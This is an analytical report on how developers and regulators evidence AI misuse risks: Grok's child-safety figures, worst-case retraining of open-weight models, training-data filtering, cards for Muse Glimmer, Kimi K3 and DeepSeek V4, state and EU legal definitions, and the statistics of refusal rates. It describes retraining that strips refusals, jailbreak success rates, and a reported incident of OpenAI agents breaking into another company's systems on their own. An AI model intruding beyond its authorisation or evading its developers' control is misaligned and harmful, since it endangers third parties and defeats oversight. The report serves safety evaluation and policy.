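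By the time of the Grok 4.6 card, xAI had a separate child-safety test suite and reported a compliance rate of zero. But it applies its extra CSAM filters only on "some deployment surfaces", and its description of the filters doesn't list those surfaces. The model may therefore be less safe in some apps than in others. xAI's jailbreak results combine all harms. Grok's compliance rate on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9% for Grok 4.6, and the card doesn't show whether any of the failures involved children.

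The OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in California by a survivor of child abuse. She alleges that Grok used real images of her abuse to generate new ones and that xAI failed to put safeguards in place. If the allegation is true, the remedy depends on how the images reached the system. Better filtering of training data would be the remedy if the model had learned from them, whereas hash matching might have stopped a user from uploading them if they were already on a list of known abuse images.

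The European Union has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, and is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that entered into force in July. Existing criminal laws are mainly useful against the person who makes or shares an image, while the ban lets regulators act against the system that produced it. A refusal rate from text conversations will do little to show that an image generator offered in Europe complies.

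## Open-weight models: evidence when anyone can retrain the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer's system safeguards then become optional, leaving only the model's own refusals. The user decides whether to install a filter, nobody monitors the conversations, and there is no account to suspend.

The user can also retrain the model, which can remove nearly all of those refusals. A 99% refusal rate applies to the version the developer uploaded, and someone who wants dangerous answers has no reason to keep using that version.

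Safeguards can also fail by accident, since companies often train open models further on their own documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that one of the best existing methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge in an already trained model quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text.

If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can add a filter or withdraw it, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The most useful evidence about an open model therefore shows what it could do once someone has removed its refusals, and how much that adds to what people can already get elsewhere.

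### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes, in August 2025. Before the release, it retrained the larger version to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It wanted to know how much an attacker could gain by retraining the model, and whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

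OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. It retrained the model using its own most effective training methods, so few real attackers could do as well. The retrained model almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that the company had rated below the High level, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

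| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

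The long-answer test shows why refusals are poor evidence of safety for an open model. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. However, the model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

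Retraining barely improved the model's cyber ability. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so refusals hadn't lowered its scores. The retrained version did slightly better on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score was still below o3's. In simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they got hints.

Most of the cyber failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach. That was reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but developers are working hard to improve these skills, so the result is weak evidence about later models.

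Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The comparison with o3 is the better argument because it doesn't depend on what other companies have released. However, any mistake in OpenAI's rating of o3 would also affect its assessment of gpt-oss.

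The study could have overestimated or underestimated the risk from gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. But OpenAI used simple tools and fairly little training data on the dangerous subjects, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests also used harmless questions in place of real attacks.

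Even with these limits, this is much better evidence for an open release than a refusal rate. A year earlier, the Center for AI Policy had asked Meta for similar evidence from tests of Llama 3.1 with the guardrails removed.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and retraining can bring it out again. Developers could instead try to prevent the model from learning that knowledge.

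O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data with most of the text on dual-use biology removed.

The researchers searched every document for terms on a keyword list. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two of them, which removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller set used at the end of training. A second version passed flagged documents in the smaller set to a classifier, which kept many of the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

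The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone, and a second set in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored near chance on the second set.

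Filtering did not noticeably reduce performance on common sense, reading or subjects outside biology. The strict filter removed almost a tenth of the documents, so it might have caused losses that these standard tests missed.

The researchers trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, across 10,000 training steps. The models still substantially resisted learning the missing knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

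O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so someone who could afford one could probably afford a longer one. They think good training data would be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. The protection is best seen as an added expense for the attacker, and nobody knows how large that expense would be for a frontier model.

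Filtering also has a limit, because a model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Combining filtering with another safeguard helped, but no defence the researchers tested withstood both retraining and supplied information.

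O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to give limited uplift to someone who can find the right paper, because that person could read it without the model. This is true when the person needs a single fact, but a model could add more if the task required understanding and combining many papers, which the study's questions didn't test.

OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

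The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Halving a dataset can leave the same facts in many of the remaining documents, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their keywords caught. Their models were also much less capable than gpt-oss, and a stronger model might infer some missing facts from related science.

Filtering training data appears to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to help with dangerous science but can be abusive without it. If they are right, filtering would do less to prevent a model from writing sexual stories about children, which require no specialist knowledge.

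A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described unsolved problems. Developers have also been slow to publish evidence. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful data, but none said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The 2026 cards for Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 don't report any filtering of weapons knowledge.

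### Muse Glimmer: a small model with inferred ratings

Meta released Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer. Meta trained it partly on the outputs of Muse Spark and designed it to work as an agent that uses tools and writes code. The licence allows almost any use or modification.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for the compressed version, states that Glimmer is too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three of the framework's domains. Meta tested only for chemical and biological risk, and inferred the cyber and loss-of-control ratings from the fact that Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark.

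Meta published six scores for chemistry and biology. On three of the biology tests, the results can be set beside those that Meta gave for Muse Spark in April:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Virology | 37.0% | 48.0% | 49.7% |

Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from China, on all six tests. Against two open models of similar size, it came first on two tests, including one on laboratory protocols. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". Meta also ran its tests of attackers' bottlenecks and reached the same rating, but didn't publish the scores.

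The inferred cyber rating is plausible, since an outside company tested Muse Spark's hacking ability and found that it couldn't complete an attack on a network. But a small model trained for agent work can beat a larger one at some tasks, and users can connect Glimmer to any software. Meta could have checked its inference by giving Glimmer the same tests.

Meta doesn't report any tests of Glimmer after hostile retraining. The training measures in the card are mainly examples of safe behaviour and reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations, and an attacker can undo these kinds of protection. Meta recommends adding guardrails, but an attacker won't add them.

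Meta named child safety as a critical risk for Llama 4 but doesn't mention it in the Glimmer card. Meta does state in the card that the model is not intended for people under 18, but this age limit doesn't address what the model might produce about children. Meta lists "content safety" as one of four areas of testing but gives no violation rate. The two safety benchmarks Meta publishes cover privacy and prompt injection.

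Glimmer's limited ability is still a reasonable basis for releasing it, because an attacker who retrains it would find it hard to turn a small model into a frontier one. The evidence would be more convincing if Meta had tested this by retraining Glimmer, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4: cards without weapons tests

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. In the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by July 27 and to give more detail on training and evaluation in a technical report. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as Glimmer, so few people could run it at home, but a company or a government could.

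Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card compares the model with competitors on dozens of benchmarks, but it has no safety section and gives no results for weapons, child safety or resistance to misuse. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, notes that the card doesn't disclose the training datasets or how Moonshot collected them.

Refusals appear only in a footnote about a coding benchmark that included some security tasks. Moonshot reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks, while Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to another model on 13. It gives these counts because refusals and switches could lower its rivals' scores, but it gives no figure for Kimi K3. Refusals on security tasks could mean that a safeguard is working or that it is too strict, but Moonshot treats them in this table only as a disadvantage.

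The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supplied some of the missing evidence on cyberattacks. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

| Cyber test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader | Most capable US models |
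|---|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits for known flaws, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that reached the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | Not stated in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take human experts about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the model would probably do worse against a well-run company.

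For an ordinary attacker, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the leading American models may be smaller than the large gap in their scores. The two institutes had switched off the American models' system safeguards to measure their full ability, and public users don't get that version. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 running on Moonshot's own service, with a filter, to the model running from the released weights, without one. This comparison could help show what the filter contributes, but reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second, so a difference in results could come from the filter or the reasoning setting.

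Kimi K3 also did better than Muse Spark on two of the three biology tests in Meta's results. Meta had rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, partly because of its scores on these tests. Kimi K3's scores aren't enough to give it the same rating, because Meta also relied on the bottleneck tasks and reports no Kimi K3 result for them. But the scores are a good reason for someone, most obviously Moonshot, to run the bottleneck tasks on Kimi K3.

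The model card for DeepSeek V4, which DeepSeek (2026) published in April, also does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or child safety. It covers the model's design, licence, intended uses and data. DeepSeek says it removed personal information from the training data. Its terms of service apply to people who use the model through its API, while those who download the weights need only follow the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence.

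In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 98% to 100% of tests on CBRN weapons, cyberattack and terrorism. The tests didn't measure whether the answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack. For an open model, that matters more than how easily the safeguards fail, and DeepSeek's card doesn't address it.

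### How much does one more release add?

Developers usually justify releasing a model despite some risk by arguing that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available, is small. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier models, because it would have few ways to intervene after release. Meta made a similar comparison for Glimmer. If an attacker can already download Kimi K3, withholding a weaker model does little to stop them and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

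Releasing a model's weights has substantial benefits. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and test it without the developer's permission, as Agarwal did with Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how missing knowledge affects them. Users can also keep private data on their own computers by running the model there.

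When Glimmer came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 14-page essay that wide access to advanced AI is safer than control by a few large companies (Shah, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models*). This argument is persuasive for many uses, including cyber defence, where software maintainers can use the same model as attackers to find and repair flaws. It is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

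Marginal risk can also be small for every release and still add up. Suppose that the best downloadable model scores 50% on a test of dangerous ability, and that a score of 80% would indicate a serious threat. If each new model improves on the last by *d* percentage points, the score after *n* releases is

*a* = 50 + *n* × *d*.

With *d* = 3, the tenth release reaches 80%, even though no developer added more than three points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend also considering absolute risk. A fixed threshold would stop the tenth release, but a rule based only on marginal risk would allow all ten.

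The comparison also depends on which models are already public. In July, Kimi K3 was so far behind the leading American models in cybersecurity that releasing the weights of one of those models would have given the public much stronger capabilities. Keeping weights private therefore still keeps some dangerous abilities from the public, but perhaps not for long. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. If open models stay that close, keeping weights private gives defenders less than a year to prepare.

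Zuckerberg argues that restricting foreign open models would not work. If he is right, one company's restraint has a limited effect, since a rival abroad may soon release a similar model. But every developer could use this argument to justify its own release.

Meta may face this problem with its own models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "soon". The original Muse Spark's "moderate or lower" weapons rating depended on monitoring and on the finished product's refusals, and people who download the weights of version 1.2 can avoid both. Unless the new version is worse at biology or Meta has found protections that survive retraining, Meta's April evidence would count against the release. Meta could point out that Kimi K3 is already available, but it chose not to rely on that kind of comparison when rating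 Muse Spark.

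## Legal definitions: California, New York and the European Union

Developers drew up their own lists of critical risks, but California, New York and the European Union now have official ones. The two states set thresholds for casualties and damage that a harm must meet to qualify, while the EU's code of practice names kinds of risk without setting a number. These definitions largely determine what a developer must assess and how much the public sees.

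### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
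- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
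- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. It also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property.

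The casualty figure fell from more than 100 people to 50 while the bill was in the legislature, according to two analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as catastrophic in California but not as severe under OpenAI's framework.

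New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* puts the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damage of $1 billion. The original act banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

New York's governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers smaller disasters. It also removes the ban, so a developer can find a serious risk and still release the model, as long as it publishes the required summaries and follows its own framework. The amendments weaken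 the act overall, because the ban was the only part that applied directly to the decision to release.

### Four named risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that the rules will apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warns that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

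The code specifies four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as serious threats to public health or fundamental rights.

For each of the four risks, the code requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and has no level above Critical, so it would seem to need another cyber tier to follow the code, perhaps in a separate document. It would also have to assess manipulation, although it stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.

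### Three harms under each definition

| Harm | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Covered if the model gives expert-level help and one incident could pass the casualty or damage threshold | Always assessed; no minimum number of victims |
| Large cyberattack | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and one incident could pass the threshold | Always assessed, even if a person directs the attack |
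| Generation of child sexual abuse material | Not covered | Not one of the four; a developer might identify it as an additional risk |

Biological weapons fit all three definitions easily. In California and New York, "expert-level" describes the model's help, not the user, so the definition covers a beginner who gets expert guidance from it. The definition leaves out a series of small attacks that each injure 20 people, because the casualties must come from a single incident. It also leaves out conventional explosives, which aren't on the list of weapons, unless the model itself carries out an attack without human oversight or evades control.

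The exclusion for public information works somewhat like the internet baseline in an uplift study, but it covers only information available from sources other than foundation models. A developer therefore can't invoke it just because a rival's open-weight model already provides the same information. This weakens the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI and Meta used for their open models, at least as a way to avoid the legal definition.

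The definition of a cyberattack is narrow because it excludes attacks that people direct. If a criminal gang used a model to write its exploits but chose each target itself, the attack would fall outside this part of the definition even if it did $2 billion of damage. This is a serious gap, since attackers who work closely with a model are a more familiar threat than a model acting alone. The code is better on this point because its definition of cyber offence includes help for malicious people.

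In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems on their own, but there is no sign that they killed anyone or did a billion dollars of damage. California also requires developers to report some smaller "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI's duty to report such an attack in California would probably depend on whether the agents had used that kind of deception. The EU's code of practice has no damage threshold for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives developers five days to report one.

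Child sexual abuse material falls outside the states' definition because of both the severity threshold and the list of causes. A model can help people abuse thousands of children without any single incident seriously injuring more than 50 of them. Even if California lowered its threshold to one victim, an ordinary case would still not qualify, because generating the material isn't among the listed causes.

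Under the EU code, a developer could include this harm as a risk to fundamental rights. It could also argue that the risk isn't systemic, because the chairs describe systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much older image generators can produce abuse material. The EU's separate ban on systems that generate it, which applies from December 2, 2026, doesn't depend on whether the risk is systemic. Even if a developer leaves this harm out, the code might require a report afterward, since developers have 15 days to report incidents in which their model led to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health.

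### What developers must publish

The full duties in California and New York apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table shows the main requirements for these developers and for companies that follow the EU code.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
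| What the developer may withhold | Trade secrets; details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law requires it to withhold | Same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| What goes only to an authority | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Full model report; incident reports |
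| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU penalty is for breaking the AI Act, because the code is voluntary. That penalty could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

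California and New York require nearly identical frameworks, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can use this wording to reject a vague framework. It can also consider requiring developers to publish more.

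In California and New York, a developer can put the required information in its model card. The developer can then face a penalty for a materially false or misleading statement in the card about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

But the laws require only summaries. Meta's Llama 4 card would probably have failed this requirement for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta described its tests without giving any results. One sentence stating that the tests found no catastrophic risk might be enough to meet it. Neither law requires refusal rates or the number of prompts, and Meta can lawfully leave child safety figures out of its Muse Spark report.

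Under California law, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish only basic details, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. If Moonshot AI's revenue is below that amount, California would not require it to add weapons results to the Kimi K3 card.

In both California and New York, a developer that redacts a document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. This is a good rule, but it covers only text that the developer wrote and then removed, so a developer that writes a short summary from the start has little to redact.

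### The EU's model report

The code's model report is much more demanding than either state's public report. Before a developer puts a model on the market, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a version without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report must include:

- a detailed explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold;
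- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a description of every safety measure and its limitations.

These requirements address several weaknesses in the public cards. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic doesn't say what result would put a model above its CB-2 weapons threshold. The first item would require Anthropic to give the AI Office something close to that information. The random samples would let the AI Office check whether a grader had counted useless answers as dangerous or missed dangerous ones.

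The code also covers open-weight models better than the state laws do. It requires safety measures to withstand adversarial pressure, such as retraining, and to suit the way the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't rely on refusal training unless it has good evidence that the training withstands such pressure. Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed.

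Only the developer and the AI Office will see most of this evidence. That is reasonable for details that could help an attacker, but many of the figures missing from model cards, such as the number of prompts in a test, would not help anyone build a weapon. Outsiders will have to trust that the AI Office reads the reports carefully. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit expanded to 100 people.

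### Illinois adds an annual audit

Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside a company to check its claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but they can report only what they happen to see.

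Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's and New York's, and the same maximum penalties as New York's.

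MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that auditors must check whether a company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The public will get a summary. California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from the final law.

An audit should make it harder for a company to promise a test in its framework and then skip it, but it won't necessarily show whether the test was any good. Audits could also encourage vague promises, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to get an outside review when a model reaches a particular score than a promise to use its judgement. The same problem exists in California and New York, because both penalise large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks.

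Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois definitions closely follow those of California and New York. The audits will therefore probably not cover tests for child sexual abuse material, unless a developer chooses to include them in its framework.

### Have developers changed their categories?

The laws mostly made existing practice compulsory. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated before California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers already had frameworks, but found that their reporting was inconsistent.

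Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company keeps alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest sign of a response to the law. If Anthropic's cyber tiers come from that framework, the law may have led the company to set a formal threshold for cyberattack. However, Anthropic had already been testing its models' cyber skills for years, so the law may have changed its documentation more than its testing.

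California penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but the penalty may not cover promises that appear only in a voluntary policy. If so, a company with two frameworks could put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where the attorney general couldn't enforce them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws on both the EU code and SB 53, so a single document could probably serve both.

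xAI dated its new framework December 31, 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. The timing strongly suggests that xAI was preparing for the law, though it already had a framework from August. The new framework's main subjects match the law's concerns. SB 53 does not require a framework to cover the sexualised images that people were making with Grok that same week.

### A useful minimum, or too narrow a list?

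Even a modest law can stop a company from quietly doing less than before. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. Doing the same today with a model above the computing threshold would risk a penalty in California, where developers must publish the report by the time they release the model. They must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations around the world.

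The argument against these laws is that developers tend to treat a legal minimum as a target. A safety team with limited time will first do the work that regulators can penalise it for skipping, and a lawyer may advise against publishing figures that no law requires. Harms outside the legal list could then get less attention than they would have if there were no list.

There is little evidence so far that this has happened. Developers excluded child sexual abuse from their frameworks before the state laws took effect, so the laws copied an existing gap, but they could make it last. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". New York's regulator, however, can recommend any change to the act, and the EU code requires developers to consider risks beyond the four named ones.

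Legislators could fairly leave child sexual abuse material out of the definition of catastrophic risk because it is already illegal, but criminal law doesn't require a developer to tell parents how often its model fails. A state could require developers to publish a violation rate for child safety, along with the number of prompts, without calling the harm catastrophic. New York's regulator may be able to do this without a new law, because it can consider additional publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

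## How much the published figures prove

California and New York let developers summarise their test results, but many cards give refusal rates to a tenth of a percentage point. That precision can mislead, because results from a few hundred prompts are consistent with a wide range of failure rates, and even an exact rate may be a poor measure of the underlying danger.

### The range around a refusal rate

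Meta AI refused 98.0% of the 501 biology prompts in BioTIER, so it answered about ten. With another 501 prompts of the same kind, it might have answered six or fifteen. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a share *p* of *n* prompts, Wilson's formula, which works well for rates close to 100%, gives the interval

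(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. The result for Meta AI is 96.4% to 98.9%. The true failure rate could therefore be as low as 1.1% or as high as 3.6%, more than three times as much.

The same kind of arithmetic applies to comparisons between versions. Muse Spark Contemplating refused 95.4% of the prompts in June. If the two versions had the same true rate, a gap that large would appear by chance only about one time in 50, so the decline was probably real.

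The interval accounts only for chance variation in which prompts the testers used. It would be just as narrow if the grader made mistakes or if real attackers made quite different requests.

Readers can also calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be after a perfect score. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 1% failure rate and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%, so 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with a true rate near 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. Excluding a failure rate above 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Readers can't calculate this limit for xAI's 0.00% on child safety, because they don't know *n*.

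### When attackers try more than once

Refusal rates usually describe one attempt, but a user can try again. If each try has a 2% chance of getting a prohibited answer and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − 0.98ᵏ.

That is about 18% after ten tries and 64% after fifty.

The formula makes a strong assumption, though, that each try is independent. Suppose a product always answers the same ten of 501 prompts and always refuses the other 491. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it ten times still has only a 2% chance of success. Account monitoring can also lower the chance of success, because a user may lose access before the tenth try. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

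Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, runs public competitions in which people try to break them. In one from November 2026, reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, about 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded, but the successes were far from independent. If they had been independent, anyone who sent 11 messages would have had a 27% chance of at least one success. The 4,508 participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 (26%) ever succeeded. Many people probably gave up after a few messages, but skill also seems to matter a lot, since those who succeeded did so 133 times on average. A developer worried about a few determined experts will therefore learn little from the average success rate across all attempts.

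### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Developers seldom publish figures for account monitoring. Even good figures would be easy to misread because serious misuse is rare, and the same is true of figures for classifiers that block text.

As an invented example, suppose that a product has 10 million users and that 100 of them want help with a weapon. A monitor flags 90% of those 100 and only 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous. In general, if *b* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* the share of them that the monitor flags and *f* the share of innocent users it flags by mistake, the share of flagged users who are dangerous is

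*s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

A second check can remove most of the false positives. Suppose the monitor flags 90 dangerous users and 10,000 innocent ones. If human reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and keep 90% of the dangerous ones flagged, 81 dangerous and 100 innocent users remain. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes from the monitor. If both flag anyone who mentions anthrax, the reviewers won't clear the microbiologists the monitor wrongly flagged.

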